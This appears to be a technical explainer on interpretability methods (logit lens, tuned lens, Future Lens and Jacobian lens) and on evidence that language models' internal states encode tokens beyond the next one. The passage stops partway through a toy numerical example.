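# Reading more than the next token from a language model's internal states with vocabulary projection

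## What vocabulary projection reads, and what counts as beyond the next token

Vocabulary projection is a way to inspect a language model's internal states. It multiplies a vector from some point in the model's computation by the matrix the model uses to produce its output, which gives a ranked list of words. Researchers first used these lists to track how the model's prediction of the next word developed. The lists often contain other words too, and since about 2023 researchers have investigated whether some of them belong to text the model has yet to write or to unwritten intermediate steps toward an answer.

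### From a vector to a list of words

Language models read and write tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J-6B, the open model that Pal, Sun and colleagues studied in *Future Lens* (2023), has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens, including whole words such as "sense" and fragments such as "ulsion". To write a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, outputs one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

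A language model has a stack of layers between its input and output, 28 of them in GPT-J. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers in GPT-J. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Each block adds its output to the stream rather than overwriting it, so the stream at any depth is a sum of contributions from everything before it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, that much of the field depends on this property.

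After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row for each vocabulary token. To get a token's score, or logit, the model multiplies the vector by that token's row, number by number, and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

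The logit lens performs this last step early. Write h for the residual-stream vector after some middle layer. The final vector equals h plus everything that the remaining layers will add, and the logit lens sets that remainder to zero:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The writer nostalgebraist proposed the method in 2020. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting distributions on GPT-2 moved almost steadily towards the final distribution from layer to layer. A readout is the ranked list of tokens for one layer and one position.

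In a toy example with a three-word vocabulary and no normalisation, the stream holds two numbers, h = (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| coming | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.72 |
| fight | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.26 |
| night | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0.02 |

The logit for "night", for instance, is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5.

Suppose the model is writing a couplet. The first line ends in "fright", the second so far reads "and then she heard them", and h comes from a middle layer at "them". "Coming" ranks first and "fight" is a clear second. "Fight" may simply be the runner-up for the next position, since "she heard them fight" is good English. Or the model may be going to write "she heard them coming for a fight" and already represent the last word of the line. "Fight" could also be left over from "fright" and never appear in the text. The logits would be the same in each case,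 because a logit measures how far h points along a token's row, not where in the text, if anywhere, the token will appear.

We can't conclude much from low scores either. "Night" comes last, but the model could still end the line with it, because later layers and positions also affect the output. If the stream had a third number, and all three rows had a zero in that place, that number could take any value without changing the list. Vocabulary projection shows only the part of a vector that lies along token rows, and a model may keep a lot of information in other directions.

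### Correcting the lens

The logit lens assumes that a vector from a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the final one. This is often approximately true because layers only add to the residual stream, but Zhang and colleagues treat the assumption as the main weakness of this family of methods. In some models it fails completely. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a prediction.

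They also found that the lens is biased. Averaged over many positions, it gave certain tokens consistently more probability than the model's final layer did. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 or 5 bits in most layers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For comparison, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. This bias matters when looking for unexpected words in a readout, because a token that the lens consistently overweights will eventually appear where it seems meaningful.

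The remedy that Belrose and colleagues proposed is the tuned lens. For each layer they train a square matrix A and an offset vector b, which together carry the layer's vector into the coordinates of the final layer, and then proceed as before:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Training does not change the model. It starts from an A that changes nothing and adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, averaged over ordinary text. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Matching the model's own output does not reward the map for learning facts about language that the model lacks, which it might learn if it were trained on the correct next token.

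Belrose and colleagues then checked whether the lens depends on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most disturbed the lens, removed those directions from the model's own vectors, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. So the tuned lens reads information that the model itself uses, at least for predicting the next token.

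The training objective rewards only agreement with the next-token distribution. If h holds a word due six tokens later, and that word has no bearing on the next token, then any probability the lens gives it counts as error, and the best A discards it. Training the lens to estimate the next token better can therefore make it worse at finding content about later tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which keeps the unembedding matrix but first applies a map built from a layer's average effect on present and later outputs.

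### A later token, an unspoken concept, a phrase

"Beyond the next token" covers several sorts of content, and a test that suits one may be useless for another.

The simplest kind of content beyond the next token is a token that appears later in the text. In an example from Pal and colleagues, a model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". At the position of "in", "New" is the next token, while "York" and "City" lie beyond it. The horizon of a decoded token is the number of tokens from the readout position to the place where it appears, so "York" has a horizon of 2 and "City" a horizon of 3. Researchers can easily check this kind of content against the text that follows, but a correct match is easy to overrate, because "York" is a fair guess once "New" is the likely next token.

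An intermediate concept is one that a model uses to reach its answer but never outputs. To name the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo, a model that works through the question must identify Japan before it gets to the yen, yet "Japan" appears in neither the question nor the answer. To test for such a concept, researchers need questions whose intermediate step they already know, so they can look for that step in the middle layers.

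Some unspoken words in a readout are harder to score. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, counting to five while instructed to introspect. The Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. These words look like a record of progress through the task. But nobody can say in advance that counting to five requires representing "halfway", whereas the Tokyo question does seem to require representing Japan.

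Vocabulary projection also has no single output for a unit of several tokens. W_U has separate rows for "New", "York" and "City", but no row for "New York City". If "New" tops the readout, it could be part of the city's name, part of a newspaper's name or an ordinary adjective. Words that the vocabulary splits into fragments have the same problem, because only the fragments can appear in the list. The basic Jacobian lens shares this limit. Finding "City" at a horizon of 3 doesn't establish that the model represents the full name as a unit. The model might hold three separate predictions, or represent "New York" and leave the rest for later. Showing that it represents the whole unit requires a method that can read the unit at once and distinguish it from its parts.

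### Decodable, used, or shaping the text

Researchers can make three claims of increasing strength about any kind of content found in a vector. The weakest is that the content is decodable, meaning that an observer with access to the vector can recover it. A stronger claim is that the model uses the content, so its output would differ without it. The strongest is that the content shapes the words that lead up to it, as when a poet chooses the start of a line to suit the rhyme at the end.

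To show that a token can be decoded from a vector, one needs a baseline for how well it could be predicted without the vector. The usual alternative to a lens is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from internal vectors. A large part of the lens's appeal is that, unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples, but both can give misleadingly good results. Pal and colleagues compared their methods with a bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another. It correctly predicted 20.1 per cent of the tokens just past the next one, so a decoder that reached 20 per cent would have given no evidence about what the hidden vector contains.

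In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used a cruder baseline. They trained probes on general text to predict the token eight places ahead, and the probes did no better than predictions based on token frequency alone. They then turned to couplets, such as one whose first line ends in "fright" and whose second ends in "night". The rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, and probes reading the vector at the line break predicted it far better than the general-text probes predicted tokens at the same distance. This suggests that the models carry information about the rhyme that they do not carry about distant words in general.

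A decoding result that beats its baseline may not be evidence that the model is planning ahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning.

To show that a model uses the content, researchers have to change the internal vector and watch the output. They have a few standard ways of doing this:

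- Steering adds a chosen direction to an internal vector, or subtracts it, to make some content stronger or weaker.
- Ablation removes a component or a direction, commonly by setting it to zero or to its average value.
- Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the one the model computed at the corresponding point on a different input.

A swap, a narrower relative of patching, exchanges the amounts of two directions within one vector and leaves the rest alone.

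In the toy case, ablating the "fight" direction turns (2, 1) into (2, 0). The logit of "fight" drops from 1 to 0, and the probability of "coming" rises from 0.72 to 0.87. The next token is still "coming", so checking only which token comes next would show no change. One would have to let the model finish the line and see whether "fight" still appeared. The logit of "night" also falls, from −1.5 to −2, because its row overlaps with that of "fight". A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so such overlaps are unavoidable, and intervening on one word always affects its neighbours to some degree.

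A model doesn't always use the information that can be decoded from its internal states. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break. When they replaced that vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, the models kept the original rhyme. Replacing the vector at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. One explanation they consider is that attention copies information about the rhyme word to the line break, but later computation doesn't use that copy.

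Claims made from vocabulary projection alone deserve the same suspicion. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues rate the technique as correlational and as needing little compute, and they give their highest ratings for causal strength to methods that intervene. Yet they also describe work by Wendler and colleagues (2024), who applied the logit lens to multilingual models and found that the middle layers tend to give English words even when the text is in another language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this confirms English as an internal pivot for reasoning. By their own ratings, the readouts cannot confirm that. The readouts show that English words can be decoded from the middle layers, but testing whether the models use those words to reason would require an intervention.

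The claim that content shapes the text before it needs still more evidence. Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans for a word if it meets two conditions. It must have an internal representation that causes it to write that word at some point after the next token (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may well stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so the representation would meet only the first condition.

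The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" works differently, because the next token should be "an" if the word after it is "accountant" and "a" if it is "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen worked with features, which are directions that an auxiliary network learns to pick out and that often have a recognisable meaning. In Qwen-3 models, setting the features for the planned noun to zero made the correct "an" less likely. They also tested whether the "accountant" direction merely happens to overlap with the output row for "an", much as "fight" overlaps with "night" above. When they held the model's other features fixed, so that only this direct overlap could act, the effect became much weaker. The planned noun therefore seems to work largely through intermediate features that promote the article, which fits the idea of planning better than direct overlap would.

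Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn the idea into a two-step test. They first project a feature's direction through the unembedding matrix and check whether a future token ranks near the top. Then they subtract that direction at an early position and let the model continue. They count the result as planning only if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the future token, and removes the future token from the text.

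One of their cases is a short program that sorts pairs by their second element. When Gemma-2-2B was about to write a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come eight tokens later as the index of that element. The comma depended on this feature. With the feature suppressed, the model wrote a closing bracket instead, and the "1" never appeared.

Nainani and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the checklist. Pushing a vector hard enough makes the model produce gibberish, which also has a different next token, different intermediate tokens and no sign of the target word. They label such cases "can't say", along with cases where the target already occurs in the prompt and the feature may only be detecting it there. A comparison with random directions helps to separate a specific effect from general damage. In such a comparison, Hanna and Ameisen found that zeroing randomly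 chosen features occasionally hurt the model's answers, but amplifying random features never produced the improvement that came from amplifying the features for the planned word.

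## Maps trained to predict later tokens

The tuned lens is trained to match a model's next-token distribution, so it discards information that bears only on later tokens. For *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues trained maps on a target later in the text to test whether one residual-stream vector, from a single layer at position t, is enough to predict what the model will write at t+2 and after. They tested horizons from 1 (the next token) to 4 on GPT-J-6B.

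A decoder that predicts the token at t+2 from a single vector has less information than GPT-J has when it generates that token. GPT-J draws on the vectors at every earlier position through attention, and it also has the token at t+1. The decoder has only the information that earlier layers have already put into that one vector.

### Four decoders for one vector

The simplest decoder maps the vector directly to one logit per vocabulary token. Pal and colleagues trained a separate linear map of this kind for each of GPT-J's 28 layers and each of the four horizons. They trained each map to predict the distribution that GPT-J itself gives at the later position, using 100,000 token positions with an average of 518 tokens of context. These came from the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on. This decoder doesn't use W_U, so it has to learn its own row for every token in the vocabulary.

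The other linear decoder keeps W_U. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New". It then computes a new final-layer vector at "New", and W_U turns that vector into a prediction of "York". The decoder estimates this future vector from the one at "in". For a horizon of k, training looks for a matrix A such that

A h(t) ≈ h_final(t + k − 1)

and the readout is softmax(W_U norm(A h(t))). With k = 1 this is nearly the tuned lens.

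Both maps can miss content that GPT-J would need several more layers to turn into words. Pal and colleagues therefore also used GPT-J itself as the decoder, which required no training. They ran it on a generic prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" followed by an opening quotation mark. At some layer, they replaced the vector at the prompt's last token with the original text's vector from the same layer, then ran the remaining layers. If GPT-J continues with "New York City", which nothing in the generic prompt suggests, the inserted vector must have carried that information.

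A failed transplant is harder to interpret, because the vector may hold the information in a form that this prompt doesn't bring out. The fourth decoder replaces the words of the prompt with ten trainable input vectors that need not match real words. For each layer, Pal and colleagues kept GPT-J frozen and trained the ten vectors on 10,000 of the training positions, to minimise the KL divergence between GPT-J's distributions in the transplanted run and in the original text. Prompts trained for horizon 2 worked best and also worked at horizons 3 and 4, while prompts trained for other horizons did poorly at horizon 2. Later methods that transplant vectors, including Patchscopes and ParaScopes, target longer stretches of text.

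In both kinds of transplant, the researchers supply the tokens in between, whereas the linear maps predict later tokens without them. To test for "York", the researchers append "New" to the prompt, and to test for "City" they append "New York".

### Accuracy by distance and by layer

The test set was another 1,000 positions, all where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. A decoder's prediction counted as correct when its top token matched GPT-J's top token at the later position. The table gives each decoder's accuracy at its best layer, in per cent.

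| Decoder | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to final-layer vector | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant, fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Transplant, learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Bigram model | – | 20.1 | – | – |

The highest score beyond the next token is 48.4 per cent, which the learned prompt reaches at horizon 2. This is more than double the bigram model's score. The linear maps beat the bigram model by 7 to 9 percentage points, while the fixed prompts barely beat it.

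Results are harder to compare across horizons. The linear maps get worse with distance, as expected. The fixed prompts get better, most likely because at horizon 4 GPT-J is given three tokens of the real continuation, which would help even if the transplanted vector carried no information. A fair baseline for horizons 3 and 4 would use the same prompt and supplied tokens without the vector, but the only baseline built from text statistics is the bigram model, which Pal and colleagues ran only for horizon 2. The learned prompt's 46.9 per cent at horizon 4 is therefore weaker evidence than its 48.4 per cent at horizon 2.

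Accuracy also depended on the layer. Next-token accuracy peaked at the last layer, as expected, because the model applies W_U there to predict the next token. For horizon 2, the learned prompt was most accurate at layer 14, halfway through the model. Pal and colleagues infer that middle layers encode the information about later tokens.

This is expected, because later positions never read the last layer's vector. The attention block in each layer reads the vectors that the layer below produced at earlier positions, and no layer follows the last one. Any information the last vector holds about later tokens therefore can't help the model to write them, and training rewards that vector only for predicting the next token. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) found related evidence by comparing each layer's token probabilities with the final ones. The middle layers already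 came close to the final next-token distribution, especially in large models, so specialisation for the next token begins well before the output.

The same fact about attention makes the transplant experiment exaggerate the pattern. A vector transplanted after layer 28 can change only the next token, because GPT-J's computation at later positions does not use it. At that layer, accuracy for horizon 2 therefore comes entirely from the prompt and the supplied token. The method would produce some decline towards the last layer whatever the late vectors contained.

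In one example of the effect, Pal and colleagues applied the learned prompts to every vector that GPT-J computed for "Marty McFly from" and printed the most likely four-token sequence for each. At the word "from", several early layers gave sequences that began with a place name, such as Australia. Later layers gave sequences that began with "movie", and layer 25 gave "Back to the Future". At layer 28, the sequence began with "Back", the correct next token, but continued incorrectly.

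### Predictable text

A decoder can predict later tokens from a vector that contains no information about them. If h points strongly along the direction for "New", a linear map can learn to send that direction to "York", so the map contains a rough bigram table. The bigram baseline controls for this, but it is a weak baseline because h normally also contains a good deal of information about the preceding text. A predictor with access to the topic and the last few words would do better than 20 per cent without any information about the model's later output.

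The learned prompt's accuracy at horizon 2 rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26 per cent where confidence was below 30 per cent to 95 per cent where it was above 90 per cent. Pal and colleagues suggest using this confidence to judge when to trust the readout. But a model is most confident in set phrases, boilerplate and memorised passages, where one token determines the next few. About 64 per cent of the tokens at horizon 2 were shorter than four characters, and 17 per cent were punctuation. The researchers also biased the sample towards easy text by testing only where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

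The decoder's accuracy was slightly lower on names of several tokens, such as "New York City", at 44, 42 and 37 per cent for horizons 2, 3 and 4. It should have been higher if the decoder succeeded mainly by completing long names. So the result doesn't depend on such names, though other kinds of predictable text could still account for much of it.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model's output at each position predicts only the next token, so it isn't obvious why its internal vectors should be informative about later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at position t for use at a later position, even though it is irrelevant to the next token. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later.

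Ordinary training allows for both. Imagine that the model had a separate copy of its weights, θ_i, for each position i, and let ℓ_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j. The gradient that drives training is then

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i. The terms with j > i exist because position j reads from position i through attention, and they adjust the computation at i to improve the prediction at j. Wu and colleagues trained models without the j > i terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier vectors, but training never adjusts those vectors to help later positions. The myopia gap is the difference between its loss and an ordinary model's, and it measures how much pre-caching reduces the loss.

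The first experiment used a task that requires pre-caching. The input is a series of random numbers. At each position, a small two-layer transformer must either repeat the current number or, with probability p, give the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers x. The efficient strategy is to compute each sine when its number arrives and add them up later, since computing ten sines in a single layer is much harder. When p was 0.01, any given sine had about a 90 per cent chance of never being needed. The ordinary model computed it anyway and reached a loss of 0.096. The myopic model's loss was 1.10, not far below the 1.26 for always answering zero.

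The result was different for natural language, where myopic training did almost as well as ordinary training. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. The features it computed to predict the next token were nearly enough for predicting later tokens too.

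A small gap shows that a model could manage without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still do a lot of it. A further experiment trained another network whose earlier vectors came from the frozen ordinary model, so the new network only had to predict the next token. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that the ordinary model gives up very little next-token accuracy to help later positions.

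Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture to multiply four-digit by eight-digit numbers. The ordinary model got 99 per cent right and the myopic one 26 per cent, so the architecture wasn't the obstacle.

They also tested the effect of model size by continuing to train Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using each method on 10 million short sequences. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. This experiment isolates pre-caching less well than the one on GPT-2, because the Pythia models had already had ordinary training. Some of the gap may come from adapting a model that had come to rely on pre-caching, and that effect could itself grow with size. The trend makes some pre-caching in GPT-J plausible, but the experiment didn't measure it, and the largest model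 tested was less than half the size of GPT-J.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's computation before the output layer into discrete codes and estimated how much information the codes carried about later tokens. The amount depended on the task. On text generated from a formal grammar, the information faded after the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, it stayed comparatively high at long range, even in models with ordinary next-token training. The codes summarised the computation over the whole prefix, so the results provide little evidence about how much a single vector holds.

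Weight sharing may also be a third source of information about later tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) splits the training signal for a feature at a given position into a direct part, a pre-cached part and a shared part. The shared part exists because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. A feature that is useful at some positions may therefore also appear at others where it helps predict neither the next token nor any later one. A decoder might pick up the feature there, and reading it as preparation for later tokens would be a mistake.

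A model can plan when it only leaves breadcrumbs, and it can pre-cache information without planning. A model that represents "accountant" early in order to choose "an" over "a" meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, but the noun also helps predict the next token, so myopic training could produce the same behaviour. A model that stores a sine for later has pre-cached it, even though the sine doesn't affect any word in between. Neither the myopia gap nor a decoder's accuracy is therefore enough to determine whether a model plans its words.

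### A forecast that affects the next token

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) also applied Future Lens to newer models, to study the choice between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the first sound of the following word, which has a horizon of 2 when the model predicts the article. The models were instruction-tuned, had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and came from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families.

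Kim and Lee began with the models' token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. They trained a linear classifier on words with regular spelling and found a direction that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds. In the Llama model, the classifier also sorted all 41 exceptions correctly, including "hour", which starts with a vowel sound, and "university", which starts with a consonant sound. After they removed that direction, a new classifier did no better than chance.

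Next they tested whether the models use the sound direction. They made 500 artificial tokens that differed from one another as real words do, and varied only the amount of the sound direction in each. They put each token into a Chinese sentence for the model to translate and measured which article it preferred after "I saw". As the amount increased, all three models shifted from preferring "a" to preferring "an". The tokens had never occurred in training, so the models could not have memorised their articles.

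Kim and Lee also applied Future Lens and a map in the reverse direction at the position just before the article. They conclude that at this position the models predict the word after the article and choose the article to match that word's sound. This goes further than the original experiment on GPT-J because it links a decoded later token to the token before it. In the translation test, however, the predicted word was already in the prompt, so a model can copy it from the source sentence, which is easier than selecting a word that isn't in the prompt.

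### Drafting several tokens at once

Most recent work on predicting later tokens aims to speed up text generation. A model normally needs one full pass through its layers for each token. In speculative decoding, a faster predictor drafts several tokens, and the model then checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match its own choices. A wrong guess wastes time but doesn't change the output. The speed-up therefore depends on how often the guesses are right, regardless of where the information behind them came from.

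The drafting components closely resemble the decoders of Pal and colleagues. The usual design, set out in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), applies vocabulary projection after a trained map. Several prediction heads each compute a vector at every position, and the model's W_U turns each vector into a distribution over one later token. *EntMTP* (2026) describes two systems that add heads to an existing model. Medusa's heads each take the model's final-layer vector and predict their tokens independently, like the linear maps. Hydra's heads also take the tokens drafted so far, much as the transplants receive the tokens in between, except that Hydra's tokens are guesses.

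How much a head's success shows about the original model depends on whether training changed only the head or the model as well. If the model stays frozen, the head can use only information already in the vector and regularities of text that the head has learned. A larger head can learn more of these regularities, so the bigram problem grows with the head's size. If training also changes the model, the vectors change too, and a good prediction may rely on information that training added to them.

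*On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* found that heads trained with the model and W_U frozen predicted the second token less accurately than heads trained along with the model, whichever joint training strategy was used. The improvement from joint training suggests that the original vectors lacked some of the information, or held it in a form that the heads couldn't use. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) trains models from the start to predict several tokens at every position. This objective directly rewards representing later tokens, which ordinary training doesn't, so results from these models aren't evidence of what ordinary models represent.

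In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) appended placeholder tokens to the question "what is two plus two?" and found the correct later tokens among an ordinary model's top 200 logits at those positions. Fine-tuning with special mask tokens moved the correct tokens into the top 10. They also added a small network that takes the previously chosen token into account, which made the predicted sequences more coherent. With eight extra tokens per step, an 8-billion-parameter model generated code and mathematics nearly five times as fast.

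The original weights stay frozen, and a switch activates the trained additions only at the mask positions, so predictions at real tokens are unchanged. But the drafts come from the mask positions, where the altered network runs. Part of the training moves each mask's final-layer vector towards the vector that the original model will compute once the real tokens are in place, which is also the target of the second linear map in *Future Lens*. The title's claim about what the model "knows" rests mainly on the top-200 result, but ranking a token in the top 200 is much weaker than predicting it.

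Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026) predict later tokens without any training in *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*. They set each mask token to the average of the prompt's input embeddings, append it to the text and read the frozen model's output there. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the number of tokens generated per second by up to 26 per cent. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they also compared the vector at a mask with the vector at the real token that later took its place. In the late layers, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, reached about 0.45 when the token predicted at the mask was correct and 0.35 when it was wrong.

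Because the method has no trained component, these predictions can only come from the original model's weights. But they don't show that the information was in any one vector. Each mask position passes through every layer and attends to the whole preceding text, so the model may compute the later token at the mask position itself. Testing the vector at position t would require stopping the mask from attending to any other position, which would probably make the drafts worse.

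## How the Jacobian lens is built and used

Trained decoders like those in *Future Lens* may succeed partly because of their own training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, which isn't trained to predict anything. Its map comes from the model's own derivatives, which measure how much a slight change in an internal vector would change the model's present and later outputs.

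### From a small change to an average matrix

Take the residual-stream vector at layer l and position t of some text, and add a small vector δ to it. The remaining layers carry the change forward, so the final-layer vector at position t moves. The final vectors at later positions move too, because attention at those positions reads from position t. Earlier positions stay as they were, since attention never reads ahead. If δ is small enough, the shift at each position t' ≥ t is nearly proportional to it:

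shift in h_final(t') ≈ [∂h_final(t') / ∂h_l(t)] δ

The term in square brackets is the Jacobian, a square matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the ith number of the final vector per unit change in the jth number of the middle-layer vector. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, like GPT-J's, each Jacobian has about 16.8 million entries. Ignoring normalisation, multiplying the resulting shift in the final vector by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the change in every token's logit at position t'.

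The text stays fixed during this calculation, so the small change reaches later positions only through attention. It can't affect them by changing which word the model writes next.

A Jacobian from a single text makes a poor general-purpose map. Consider the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Gurnee and colleagues use as a test case. Strengthening a representation of spiders here should make "8" more likely. In many other texts, it should make the word "spider" more likely at some point. The first effect depends on the question about legs, while the second reflects a general disposition to say the word. To isolate the general disposition, they average the Jacobian over source positions t, target positions t' and many texts:

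J_l = E over t, t' ≥ t and texts of [∂h_final(t') / ∂h_l(t)]

For example, suppose that strengthening the spider direction raises the logit of "8" by 2 in one text out of a hundred, the one about legs. It also raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in thirty of the texts, and has no other effect on either logit. The average effects are 0.02 for "8" and 0.3 for "spider". Someone who computed the Jacobian only on the text about legs would have labelled the direction "8".

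Averaging can also hide a direction's effects. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the rest, its average effect is zero, and the lens would miss it no matter how much the model relied on it in each context.

The readout applies the average matrix and continues as the other lenses do:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The tuned lens also uses a matrix in place of J_l, but that matrix is trained to find the outputs that usually accompany a vector, whereas the Jacobian measures which outputs would change if the vector changed. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to show the model's eventual answer instead of the intermediate concepts.

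In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all the lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from its offset, which is the same for every input. At those depths, its output therefore depended little on the vector it was meant to read. The Jacobian lens has no offset. Through most of the network, it matches the model's next-token distribution less closely than even the logit lens does, as expected, because it also averages over effects on later positions.

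### Computing the matrix

A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, each with its own Jacobian. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can sum these Jacobians without computing each one separately.

1. Collect 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's pretraining data.
2. Run the model on one sequence and store the residual-stream vector at every layer and position.
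3. Choose one coordinate of the final-layer vector, say the ith, and add up its values over all positions. Backpropagate from that sum to get its derivative with respect to every stored vector.
4. At each layer, average these derivatives over the source positions. The result is row i of that layer's matrix for this sequence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every coordinate, which completes the matrices for all layers together.
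6. Process the other sequences in the same way and average the matrices, entry by entry.

Step 3 sums the effects on the target positions, although the definition averages them. *jacobian-lens*, the reference code released with the research, documents this choice. If every pair of positions counts equally, the recipe's matrix for a 128-token sequence is 64.5 times the average. Normalisation removes this constant factor, so the ranked list is the same.

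Step 5 takes the most computation. A stream with 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 backward calculations per sequence, or about 4.1 million for the full corpus, although many of them can run in parallel. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a fit for Inkling, a model with about 950 billion parameters and a stream of 6,144 numbers. The fit used 250 sequences and handled 64 coordinates at a time, which required 96 backward passes per sequence. *JLence* is an independent reimplementation that runs on a Mac, for open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One of its checks compares the computed derivatives with the measured effect of a small change to the vector, and they agree to within about 1 to 2 per cent.

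A usable lens needs far less text than the default 1,000 sequences. Gurnee and colleagues varied the corpus from 1 to 1,000 sequences and scored each lens on how well it found intermediate concepts that they knew in advance. With 10 sequences, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more text brought modest gains. Fitting with 10 sequences takes a hundredth of the default compute. The notes to the reference code suggest using about 100 sequences.

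The results also changed little when they varied the recipe:

- On Sonnet 4.5, their default measures effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts.
- Some individual Jacobians contain extreme values, so they tried the median in place of the mean. With the second-to-last layer as the target, the mean found intermediate concepts slightly better.
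- They tried holding the attention patterns fixed, so that the small change could alter what attention carries between positions but not where it looks. This sometimes gave directions whose removal affected the output more.

Which later positions to include in the average is a further choice, and it bears on how far ahead the lens can look.

Once the matrices are computed, each readout needs only one more matrix multiplication per layer than the logit lens. *U-Space* (2026) notes that the average Jacobian is specific to one version of a model but doesn't depend on the task, so the same matrices work for any prompt.

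Researchers sometimes reuse a lens across versions of a model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses one lens, fitted to the base version of Olmo-3-7B on 616 sequences, for both the base model and three further-trained versions. This keeps the comparison consistent. But if a word disappears from the readout after further training, the model may have stopped representing it, or it may now represent it in a direction that the old lens doesn't cover.

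### A toy readout

In the toy model from earlier, the stream at "them" was h = (2, 1), and the logit lens ranked "coming" first and "fight" second. Suppose that the average Jacobian for this layer has 0.2 and 1.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This J is invented for illustration. It describes a model whose later layers cancel most of the first number and amplify the second. Multiplying gives

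J h = (0.2 × 2, 1.5 × 1) = (0.4, 1.5)

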